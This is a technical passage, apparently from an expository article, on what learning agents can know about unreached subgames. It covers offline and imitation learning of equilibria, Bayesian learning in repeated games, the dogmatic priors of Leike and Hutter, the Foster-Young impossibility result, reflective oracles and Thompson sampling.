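So the learner gets the same data with the same probabilities in both environments, and its policy at a history *h*\* that it never reaches is also the same in both. Let *L*_μ(*a*) be the value it would give up in *μ* by taking action *a* at *h*\* and playing perfectly afterwards, and define *L*_ν(*a*) in the same way for *ν*. If *L*_μ(*a*) + *L*_ν(*a*) is at least *δ* for every action, then the learner's expected losses in the two environments also add up to at least *δ*, however it randomises, so at least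 one of them is *δ*/2 or more. In the entry game *δ* is 2, which gives the loss of 1 found above.

The proof assumes no limit on the learner's memory, computing power or number of rounds. But the size of *δ* matters. A learner starts to get data in the subgame once it reaches it, and if it can repair a bad first move, *δ* may be small compared with everything still to come. The lemma matters most when the first move can cause a large loss or cannot be undone.

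Pairs like *μ* and *ν* are easy to find in a large class of environments. The class that Leike and colleagues use contains every computable environment. We can change the rewards in any of these environments after any history that the learner does not reach, so that a different action is best there. The new environment is still computable, so it is also in the class. Premises 3 and 4 therefore hold automatically for a learner that rules out no computable environment.

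### Learning from records of play

Researchers have proved versions of the lemma for programs that learn a game from a fixed record of others' play. These programs cannot explore situations missing from the record, so premise 2 holds by design.

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) gives a small example in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 simultaneously picks a column. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount in the chosen cell. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff in the first of two games, followed by the payoff in the second.

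| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.5 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| **a₂** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| **a₃** | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₂, b₂) in the first game and (a₃, b₃) in the second. A record containing only these two pairs, each with payoff 0, covers both equilibria but fits either game. If player 2 chooses b₂ in the first game, player 1 loses 1 unless it plays a₂. If player 2 chooses b₃ in the second, player 1 loses 1 unless it plays a₃. The probabilities that player 1 assigns to a₂ and a₃ sum to at most 1, so in one of the games it loses at least 1/2 on average.

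A record of equilibrium play is therefore not enough to find even a Nash equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) identifies the minimum coverage needed in two-player zero-sum games. The record must include everything that could happen when either player deviates from the equilibrium in any way while the other keeps to it. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) gives a pair of indistinguishable games with sequential moves, and proves that in sequential games this coverage does not ensure that the paper's own model-based algorithm finds the equilibrium. Subgame perfection needs even more coverage, because some subgames begin only after both players have deviated.

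In imitation learning, a program learns to copy experts from a record of their actions, without access to their rewards. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a game in which the experts always keep to one chain of states. The program copies them perfectly on that chain. If one agent leaves the chain, play enters states where the experts never acted, and even an infinite record does not show what they would have done there.

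Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with the same long-run frequencies of states and actions are identical at every state they visit. If the experts visit every state, a copy that matches these frequencies perfectly is therefore the experts' equilibrium itself. If they don't, there are games where a player could gain an amount proportional to 1/(1 − *γ*) by abandoning the copied policy, where *γ* is the factor by which each step's delay shrinks a reward. No possible gain grows faster than that. The record of the experts' play also has to include their actions. In a three-state game where every state is visited, Bergerault and colleagues construct a policy that matches how often the experts are in each state but gets −1 per step, while the experts average 2/3.

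*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any algorithm that learns from a fixed record of experts' play, even one that knows how actions lead from state to state, there is a game in which its distance from Nash equilibrium stays constant however much data it gets. The paper also bounds that distance for behavioural cloning, which copies the experts' action frequencies at each state and picks at random where it has no data. The bound shrinks as 1/√*N* with *N* recorded games, but it contains a factor that compares how often a player exploiting the copied strategy would reach each state with how often the experts did. If that player would reach a state the experts never visited, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

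In these results, the gap in the data keeps the program from reaching a Nash equilibrium, even though Nash equilibrium does not require sensible plans off the path. This is because one player's behaviour in unvisited situations determines what another could gain by departing. Suppose the experts in the entry game play (Out, Fight). The record contains only Outs, so a program copying the incumbent has no reply to In to copy. If it happens to accommodate, its reply is good for the incumbent but no longer deters the entrant, who gains 1 by going In.

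### Odds that stay where they started

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a weight *w*. After each observation, it multiplies every environment's weight by the probability which that environment gave the observation, and rescales so that the weights sum to 1. Let *μ*(*h*) be the probability that *μ* gives to all the observations in *h*, taking the actions in *h* as given. Then

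*w*(*μ* | *h*) / *w*(*ν* | *h*) = [*w*(*μ*) / *w*(*ν*)] · [*μ*(*h*) / *ν*(*h*)].

If *μ* and *ν* agree on every history the learner reaches, the last factor is always 1, so the posterior odds between the two environments stay equal to the prior odds.

The weights can still change. Suppose the incumbent begins with 45% on *μ*, where fighting lowers its payoff, 5% on *ν*, where fighting raises it, and 50% on environments where entry is common. After a long run of Outs, in which it never sees a fight, the last group has almost no weight left, and *μ* and *ν* have about 90% and 10%. The incumbent is twice as confident in *μ* as before, but the odds of *μ* against *ν* are still nine to one.

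Leike's thesis uses such pairs to build a "dogmatic prior", which can keep an agent on almost any policy. For a chosen policy *π*, every environment has a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows *π* but gives zero reward forever once it departs. The prior puts weight ε on the original environments and 1 − ε on the copies. An agent that follows *π* never gets evidence for one group over the other. If values lie between 0 and 1, it expects at most ε from departing, so it follows *π* as long as it expects more than ε from *π*, even if another policy would get far more reward.

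### Subgames that play reaches too rarely

Premise 2 also covers subgames that play does reach, but not often enough. Suppose players repeat a game in separate episodes, and each episode reaches a certain subgame with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the subgame is still unseen after *N* episodes is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the subgame begins only after two moves that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, *p* is 0.0001. The probability that it is still unseen is about 0.90 after 1,000 episodes and 0.37 after 10,000. It takes about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the subgame is four such moves away, *p* is 10⁻⁸, and it will almost certainly still be unseen after 10,000 episodes.

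The lemma holds in a weaker form here. As long as the subgame is unseen, the learner has the same data in *μ* and *ν* and makes the same plans. If entry has a probability of 0.0001 per episode, the incumbent's expected loss in the subgame after 1,000 episodes is at least 0.90 in one of the two environments. The lower bound is 1 if entry never happens.

One visit is rarely enough, because payoffs usually vary. Suppose two actions in the subgame differ by 0.2 in average payoff, and each action's payoff has a standard deviation of 1 across visits. A learner that tries each action 200 times can expect to see a difference of about two standard errors, and will still pick the worse action about 2% of the time. Those 400 visits take about 4 million episodes when *p* is 0.0001. If *p* shrinks as the players' strategies converge, the learner may never make that many visits.

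A wrong plan for such a subgame lowers the average payoff very little. An incumbent that would fight in *μ* loses 2 in one episode out of 10,000, an average of 0.0002 per episode. Its strategy is therefore an ε-best response for any ε above 0.0002, but subgame perfection is assessed within the subgame, where the loss is the full 2. A learner that aims only for a high average payoff has almost no incentive to correct the plan.

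### One game without resets

The theorem of Leike and colleagues concerns a single game that never restarts. A history is the full record of the game so far, so each history occurs at most once. With two actions and two possible observations per round, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible histories after ten rounds, and the agent sees one of them. The agent cannot visit the same subgame twice, so counting visits no longer helps.

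Premise 2 now holds for nearly everything, so whether anything can be learned depends on premise 3. If an entrant goes In after 1,000 rounds and meets no resistance, it has learned how the incumbent replies to that one history. It can apply this to the next round only if its beliefs connect the two rounds. An incumbent that always accommodates and one that accommodates a thousand times and then always fights behave identically for the first thousand entries. A learner that initially considers the two equally likely will still consider them equally likely after a thousand peaceful entries.

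In an unending game with traps, one action can also permanently cut an agent off from some situations, so testing one part of the environment can prevent it from ever seeing another. An agent that played thousands of separate episodes could try both.

However, some ignorance is harmless in a single unending game. The agent will never have to act in a branch that play has already passed by, whereas if episodes repeat, a subgame missed in one episode may be reached in a later one. In the single game, the agent's unsound plans can still hurt it only at histories it could still reach.

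### What a Bayesian learner does learn

An agent that sees every history at most once can still learn to predict its own future. Write *V*_μ(*h*) for the value of its policy *π* in the true environment *μ* from history *h* onward, meaning the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let *ξ* be the agent's overall forecast, the average of all the environments in its prior, weighted by its beliefs. Leike's thesis proves that if the prior gives *μ* any positive weight, then

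*V*_ξ(*h*) − *V*_μ(*h*) → 0

with probability 1 as *h* grows, provided the agent really follows *π*. This is on-policy value convergence. Marcus Hutter had stated a weaker form in 2005. The proof has three steps.

First, *ξ* is an average that includes *μ* with weight *w*(*μ*), so it gives every history at least *w*(*μ*) times the probability that *μ* gives it. This limits the forecasts' total error. If *w*(*μ*) is 1/1,000, the expected excess error over the infinite future, measured in the logarithm of the probabilities, is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

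Second, this limit implies convergence, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. With probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that *ξ* and *μ* assign to any event over the entire remaining future under *π* shrinks to zero.

Third, a value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The averages under two forecasts differ by at most the largest difference between the forecasts' probabilities, so the values converge as well.

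None of the steps requires the environment to repeat itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Bayesian predictions of this kind converge even when the future differs from the past. Convergence does not require the usual assumptions that probabilities stay fixed or that the agent keeps returning to the same states.

The result holds even if the agent never works out which environment it is in. Its posterior odds between many environments can stay fixed forever, as long as those environments behave the same way under *π*. For example, an entrant that stays Out correctly forecasts a payoff of 0 per round whether the incumbent would fight or accommodate, but its estimate of the payoff from going In can stay wrong forever.

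Leike therefore warns that on-policy convergence does not make a policy optimal. Another policy may have a higher value in the true environment, but an agent that underrates it may never try it and so never discover this. If the agent's policy is the best one according to its beliefs, the agent ends up with a best response to beliefs that fit everything it sees, as subjective equilibrium requires.

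### Being right without having learned

By the lemma, a learner is wrong off the path in one of two environments, but it may be in the other. "Unavoidable" is therefore correct about guarantees, because for every learner that does not reach a subgame, a large enough class contains an environment in which its plan for that subgame is bad. A particular learner's plan may still be good in its actual environment, and Leike and colleagues allow for this with the hedges in the first of the two sentences.

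A prior can happen to be right. The incumbent that gives nine-to-one odds that fighting is costly plans to accommodate. If this incumbent is in *μ*, its plan is subgame-perfect from the first round, although it has no evidence to support the plan. If fighting is costly in nine out of ten markets like this one, incumbents with this prior are wrong in one market out of ten and lose 0.2 per entry on average. This loss is much smaller than in the worst case, but it depends on where the prior came from.

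A learner can also reach a Nash equilibrium by accident. A program that clones (Out, Fight) has no data on what to do after In, so it picks at random and fights half the time. In the entry game, fighting half the time is just enough to make Out a best response, so the copied pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the entrant's payoff from a peaceful entry were 1.1 instead of 1, the entrant would do better to go In against the same random choice.

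## Bayesian learners in games they know and games they do not

A Bayesian learner that gives its true environment some prior weight eventually predicts its own future correctly. When several such learners play together, each one's environment contains the others, who are learning too. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which these learners still eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. One condition is that each player knows its own payoffs. If the players have to learn the game as well, Bayesian learning can leave them far from any equilibrium.

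### Learning the opponents in a known game

In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the same players repeat a game forever, and later payoffs count for less. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. It does not know the others' strategies, so it starts with a prior over them and plays a best response to that prior. This best response is a strategy for the whole repeated game, so it takes into account how the others might later react to the player's current move.

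The main condition is that every player's prior contains a grain of truth. Let *P* be the true distribution over complete plays of the game and *Q* the player's forecast. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, writes the condition as

*Q* = *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*P*′, for some *λ* above 0 and some distribution *P*′.

A player that puts 1% of its prior on the strategies the others actually follow meets this condition with *λ* = 0.01. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the forecast assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive.

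The proof starts from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. It implies that, given a grain of truth, each player's forecast of the entire remaining game approaches the true distribution. Game theorists call this convergence merging. It occurs even though the other players are also learning, because a learner's whole procedure, updating included, gives an action after every history and is therefore a single strategy that stays the same throughout the game.

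Each player is also best responding to its forecast, because a plan that was optimal at the start remains optimal under the player's updated beliefs at every history the player expected to reach with positive probability. So after enough rounds, all players are best responding to nearly correct beliefs about the course of play, which is an approximate subjective equilibrium. The last step uses Kalai and Lehrer's companion result that behaviour in such an equilibrium approximates Nash behaviour when everyone sees every move.

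In Levy's restatement, for any ε above 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which the distribution of remaining play is always within ε of the one produced by some ε-Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The equilibrium can change from round to round, because players may rotate among several.

### Two players who might cooperate

Leike and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If each round of delay multiplies a payoff by 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30 to each player and permanent mutual defection is worth 10.

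Each player considers only one family of strategies for the other. The strategy *π*ₖ cooperates for *k* rounds and then defects forever, but if the opponent defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The strategy *π*₀ always defects, and *π*_∞, known as grim trigger, cooperates until the opponent defects.

Let each player's prior give 40% to grim trigger, 30% to *π*₀, 15% to *π*₁, and so on, halving each time. A player that adopts grim trigger gets 30 if the opponent does too and at least 9 otherwise, so it expects at least 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 9 = 17.4. A player that defects at once gets at most 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. Cooperating is therefore better, and it looks better still after each round of cooperation, which rules out another strategy that would have defected by then. The weight on grim trigger rises to about 95.5% after five rounds and 99.85% after ten. Once anyone has defected,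 every strategy in the family defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too.

Grim trigger is therefore the best response to this prior. Each player had assigned it a prior probability of 40%, and both now adopt it and cooperate forever, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Other priors can lead to a different equilibrium. A player that assigns 95% probability to *π*₀ and 5% to grim trigger expects 10.05 from cooperating first and 10.15 from defecting. If both players start with this prior, both defect forever, which is also a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach.

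### What the cooperators never find out

The two cooperators never see what follows a defection. Their beliefs about it are correct only because every strategy in the family punishes a defection in the same way. Suppose we move 8 of the 40 percentage points from grim trigger to a strategy that always cooperates. As long as both players cooperate, this strategy and grim trigger make the same moves, so the odds between them stay at four to one. After a long run of cooperation, the player believes there is about an 80% chance that a defection would end it and a 20% chance that the other player would keep cooperating.

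Suppose the opponent actually cooperates unconditionally, because it is sure that the player follows grim trigger. The player could then defect forever and get 40 instead of 30. But given its beliefs, the player expects only 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 40 = 18.4 from defecting, so it never tries. Both players are best responding to priors that contain a grain of truth, so the theorem applies. They cooperate in every round, as they would in the Nash equilibrium where both use grim trigger. But their actual strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, and therefore not a subgame-perfect equilibrium either.

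Even on the path, the ε in the theorem is necessary. Kalai and Lehrer asked whether play must eventually resemble an exact equilibrium, and Levy constructed a six-player game in which it does not. In rare rounds, four of the players randomise between two moves with probabilities that differ from one half by a small amount *δ*ₙ, because they wrongly believe that a fifth player will make a certain move with probability *δ*ₙ³. The errors *δ*ₙ³ have a finite sum, so the players' beliefs keep a grain of truth. But the squares *δ*ₙ² have an infinite sum, so an observer with an infinite record of play could distinguish it from the play of any exact equilibrium. Both conditions hold when *δ*ₙ is proportional to 1/√*n*.

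The payoffs in Levy's game are very special, and he left open whether the same thing can happen in typical games or with two players. Kalai and Lehrer had also shown that play approaches exact equilibria if we look only a fixed number of rounds ahead. Their theorem depends more heavily on the game having no last round. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition on beliefs does not imply approximate Nash play in long but finite repeated games.

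### When the players must also learn the game

Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, dropped the assumption that players know the game and gave them only subjective assessments of how their actions lead to outcomes and payoffs. Their examples include bandit problems with one or several players, and firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Players who optimise by their own assessments still converge, but only to a subjective equilibrium, which is in general correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, players' actions can depend on related signals, as drivers at a crossing respond to traffic lights.

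The merging and best-response steps of the 1993 argument still work in this setting. Only the last step, from subjective equilibrium to Nash behaviour, fails, because a player can have a false belief about its own payoffs, and changing the other players' plans may not make that belief true.

Knowing the payoffs also protects a player from very bad outcomes. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. A player that knows these rules can toss its coin and win half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. So whatever it believes about the opponent, it expects its best response to earn at least 1/2. After merging, its forecast of its own payoff is nearly right, so it earns about 1/2 or more on average. When both players learn this way, neither can average much more than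 1/2, because exactly one of them wins each round.

A player that does not know the rules has no such guaranteed minimum payoff. It has only a belief about what tossing the coin would earn, and if it expects a low enough payoff, it will never toss the coin and so never learn the actual payoff.

### Priors that expect disaster

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent defined by Hutter that gives some prior weight to every computable environment and maximises expected future reward. The paper examines whether the way this weight is distributed matters in the long run. It has only a limited effect on sequence prediction, but it can almost entirely determine how an agent behaves.

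Their version of the dogmatic prior needs only one special environment, *ν*, which behaves exactly like an ordinary universal forecast *ξ* until the agent departs from a chosen computable policy *π*, and is disastrous after that. The prior gives *ν* a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) and *ξ* a relative weight of ε/(1 + ε). The agent follows *π* for as long as the expected value of doing so under *ξ* is more than ε.

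With ε = 1/9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose that the agent's current play yields 0.5. It believes that deviating would yield 0 forever with probability 0.9 and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The agent does not deviate. After a thousand rounds, it has seen nothing that *ν* and *ξ* predict differently, so it still assigns probability 0.9 to disaster and its calculation gives the same result. If deviating would in fact yield 1 forever, the agent gives up half of the attainable value and never learns this. A single deviation could correct its belief, because *ν* gives no positive reward after a deviation, so the first positive reward would reduce the weight of *ν* to zero.

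Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy *π* and every ε above 0, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from *π*'s by less than ε in every environment. They apply this to Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the two priors differ.

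Leike and Hutter chose this prior to make the agent fail, so their result does not show that Bayesian agents with more ordinary priors behave this way. But it shows that a prior can give every environment some weight and still not guarantee good behaviour. A universal prior depends on the choice of programming language (formally, of a universal Turing machine), and Leike and Hutter note that researchers have found no natural choice.

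Fear of deviating can also be justified. Some environments contain actions that permanently destroy future reward, and there the dogmatic agent may do better than a curious one. The dogmatic agent cannot find out whether it is in such an environment without taking the risk of deviating.

### Matching pennies between dogmatic agents

Leike and colleagues put two dogmatic agents into an endless game of matching pennies. In each round, each agent chooses *α* or *β*. Agent 1 gets 1 if the choices match, agent 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. The agents see only their own actions and rewards. They do not know they are playing matching pennies, or even that another player exists.

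Agent 1's prior is dogmatic about the policy that repeats *α*, *α*, *β*, and agent 2's prior is dogmatic about always playing *α*. Play then repeats every three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | *α* | *α* | *β* |
| **Agent 2** | *α* | *α* | *α* |
| **Winner** | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |

Agent 1's reward averages 2/3 and agent 2's averages 1/3. By on-policy value convergence, each agent's forecast of its own future reward approaches the true value, which stays well above zero. We can therefore choose an ε smaller than any future reward the agents ever expect from their current policies. With dogmatic priors for that ε, each agent's current policy is the only optimal one under its beliefs, so neither agent ever changes policy.

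This is far from a Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 could win every round by always playing *α*, and agent 2 could win every round by playing *β*, *β*, *α*. Agent 2 averages 1/3 but could get 1/2 by tossing a coin, so changing agent 1's plan off the path would not make agent 2's policy a best response.

A prior over just two environments produces the same behaviour. Suppose each agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round and gives 20% probability to its true environment and 80% to a copy that gives no reward after a deviation. Deviating is then worth at most 0.2 to either agent, while staying with the current policy is worth at least 0.63 to agent 1 and at least 0.29 to agent 2 at every point in the cycle. Both agents therefore keep to the current policy forever, although each gives the truth 20% probability and predicts every one of its rewards correctly.

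Leike and colleagues point out that the 1993 theorem requires every agent to know the game and to know that the others are Bayesian. They conclude that for Bayesian agents in unknown multi-agent environments, we cannot prove any meaningful convergence result without further assumptions about the prior. The agents still reach a subjective equilibrium, but their policies are not ε-best responses to their actual environments, even at the histories they reach. Convergence to on-policy best responses in an unknown game therefore requires more than Bayesian updating and a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues achieve this convergence with Thompson sampling, whose randomness makes the agents explore.

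### Opponents that nobody can predict

The economists John Nachbar, Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already found obstacles to Bayesian learning in games, but these arise earlier, when the players try to predict each other. In their results, players fail to predict even the moves they go on to see, whereas the two dogmatic agents predict everything that happens to them.

A best response to a set of strategies often lies outside the set. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the best response to any prior over the family belongs to the family, but Leike and colleagues note that this is no longer true if we add tit for tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response may then be a strategy that neither player considered possible, in which case the players' priors no longer contain a grain of truth.

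Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, in a sense he calls neutrality, each player's optimal strategy is one that its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs can meet a diversity condition and also be learnable and consistent. Roughly, beliefs are learnable if players can learn to predict the strategies they allow for, and consistent if the players' own best responses are among those strategies.

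Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the players are Bayesian. They describe a matching-pennies game between A and B in which the loser buys the winner a treat, and the treat depends on how the coins fell. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose first that the players care only about the current round.

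If A predicts tails, A plays tails, hoping to match. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only when its two moves have exactly equal expected payoffs. If the record so far leads B to give A a 0.127 chance of heads, then B's tastes must satisfy

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake),

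where *u* is B's utility, the left side is for heads and the right side for tails. After any number of rounds, there are only finitely many possible records and so finitely many predictions that B could have made. If B's utilities come at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of the corresponding equations is zero. So in every round, at least one player is predicting badly.

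The full theorem covers players who plan ahead. Before play begins, a small random amount is added to each payoff of a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium uses all the moves. Each player knows only its own payoffs. For almost every draw of these amounts, if both players are perfectly rational, with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any prior and any learning rule that uses only the observed moves. An outside observer could still see regularities, because with some simple learning rules the long-run frequencies of the moves approach those of the equilibrium, even though the players' predictions in each round are wrong.

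Exploration would not help these players, because they know their own payoffs and see every move. Their problem is that their priors do not contain the truth. Dogmatic agents have priors that do, but they need evidence that only exploration can provide. Leike and colleagues address the first problem by using devices called reflective oracles to construct a large class of environments that also contains the best responses of Bayesian agents to priors over that class. This does not contradict Foster and Young, whose theorem allows exceptions with probability zero. When payoffs come from a continuous range, those that a program can compute have probability zero.

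How widely the prediction problem applies depends on what players need to learn. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that convergence to Nash equilibrium requires only that players be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy the opponent might use. This weaker requirement involves no contradiction in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which players do best when their choices match.

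### Agents that also predict themselves

In all of these models, a learner knows its own strategy and is uncertain only about its environment. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have beliefs about universes, each of which specifies how both the agent and its environment behave. Each agent updates these beliefs on its own actions in the same way as on its observations.

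A grain of truth now means that the prior gives some weight to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues obtain this for a very large class of universes by extending the construction with reflective oracles. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so their agents expect some similarity from the start.

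When the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agents' predictions converge to the true distribution of what happens, and the agents converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is within ε of optimal according to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between the agents instead of the believed ones. Their general convergence guarantee is for the subjective version.

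That guarantee does not cover an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. An agent that reasons from similarity can also be wrong about what an untried action would reveal about the other agents.

Suppose two exact copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma above, each considering only the current round. Let *c* be the probability each agent assigns to its copy cooperating if the agent itself cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*c*. Both have defected so far, so each expects its copy to defect if it defects, which gives defecting an expected payoff of 1. Each agent therefore cooperates only if *c* is above 1/3. Exact copies always make the same choice, so the correct value of *c* is 1, and cooperating would give each of them 3. But if both start with *c* = 0.2, they defect in every round, correctly predict each other's defection, and never observe anything that could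 change *c*.

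## The same agents with and without knowledge of the game

Leike and colleagues prove two theorems about agents with the same computing power in the same very large class of games. Agents that know the game and one another's strategies can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, while agents that have to learn these can, with probability tending to 1, come to play ε-best responses along the path of play. Wyeth and colleagues later gave fuller proofs of both theorems.

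### How players can predict each other

Suppose each player in matching pennies tries to predict the other by running the other's program. Player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on forever, so neither player ever chooses heads or tails. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley expects him to think.

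A reflective oracle breaks the loop. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a program *T* outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

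This freedom at exactly *p* prevents contradictions. For example, a program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where any answer is allowed.

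An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, *α* and *β*. Let *V*(*α*) and *V*(*β*) be the most it can expect after each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ [*V*(*α*) − *V*(*β*) + 1]

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes if *α* is better and no if *β* is better, and the agent acts accordingly. If the two are equally good, the answer can be random, and then so is the agent's action.

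In a single round of matching pennies, this forces both players to randomise. Suppose player 2 plays *α* with probability above 1/2. Then *α* is better for player 1, who wants to match, so player 1 plays it for certain. But then player 2 does better with *β* and plays that for certain, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, as does any probability other than 1/2 for player 1. So both players must play each action with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

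No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that some are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, although we cannot tell when they have settled. The program builds partial oracles that cover more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever it cannot extend one consistently.

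Programs with access to a given oracle can compute every computable strategy, and also the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors cover all the strategies such programs can compute. This gives the players a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's impossibility results do not apply because they assume that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which only makes moves that the randomised strategy plays with substantial probability. Some strategies in this class have no such counterpart.

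### Agents that know the game

The theorem for informed agents holds for every computable game. It states that there are strategies, computable with the oracle, each of which is optimal given all the others. The proof in Wyeth and colleagues has three steps:

1. Given programs for the game and for the other players' strategies, we can construct a program that estimates the environment one player faces.
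2. Given that environment, we can construct an optimal strategy. After each history, it works out the value of each action by looking ahead, averaging over what the player might observe and assuming the best later choices. It then uses the oracle to pick the better action.
3. Each player's strategy now depends on all the others. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene allows a program to use its own source code, so we can write one program that constructs every player's strategy from that code and applies the first two steps. Its strategy for each player is then a best response to its strategies for the others.

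The program never has to run itself, because the oracle answers questions about a program from its description.

Subgame perfection comes from the second step. Leike and colleagues call a policy optimal only if it achieves the highest attainable value after every history, including histories with probability zero. The constructed strategy meets this standard because it makes a separate comparison after each history, regardless of the probability of reaching that history.

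In the entry game, we rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 3. After In, the incumbent compares 2/3 for Accommodate with 0 for Fight. Its program outputs 1 with probability ½(2/3 − 0 + 1) = 5/6, so the oracle returns yes and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant compares 2/3 for In with 1/3 for Out, and goes In. The incumbent's calculation would be the same if the entrant always stayed Out.

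In the proof, the formula for a player's environment divides by the probability of what the player has seen so far. If the entrant's strategy is Out, the incumbent sees In with probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0. We can use the rules of the game and the other players' strategies to define the environment in such cases, since together they specify what happens after every history. These are enough when everyone sees every move, but when some moves are hidden, the player also needs beliefs about which of them led to its position. Kreps and Wilson addressed this problem with sequential equilibrium.

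The agents need no data about unreached subgames because they start with a correct model of those subgames. The theorem does not cover how they could have acquired that model.

### Agents that have to learn the game

Wyeth and colleagues prove that, in a known repeated game, players with priors over all strategies computable with a shared oracle satisfy the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. They also correct one point in the 2016 paper by noting that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

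When the game is unknown too, a Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment *ρ* at random, with probability equal to its current weight in the agent's beliefs.
2. Follow an optimal policy for *ρ* for a block of *H*ₜ(εₜ) rounds.
3. Update beliefs on everything observed, and draw again.

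The block length *H*ₜ(ε) is the effective horizon, the number of rounds after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining discounted reward is still to come. If each round of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is 44 rounds. The agent lets εₜ shrink towards zero, so it follows each policy long enough to see nearly all of that policy's value, even if the rewards come late.

Suppose an entrant believes there is an 80% chance that the incumbent always fights and a 20% chance that it always accommodates. A Bayesian entrant that cares only about the current round expects 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 from going In, so it stays Out forever. A Thompson sampler has a 20% chance of drawing the accommodating incumbent each time, and goes In when it does. The probability that it is still Out after ten draws is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and after twenty draws about 1%. Once it goes In, it learns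 from the incumbent's first reply which kind it faces.

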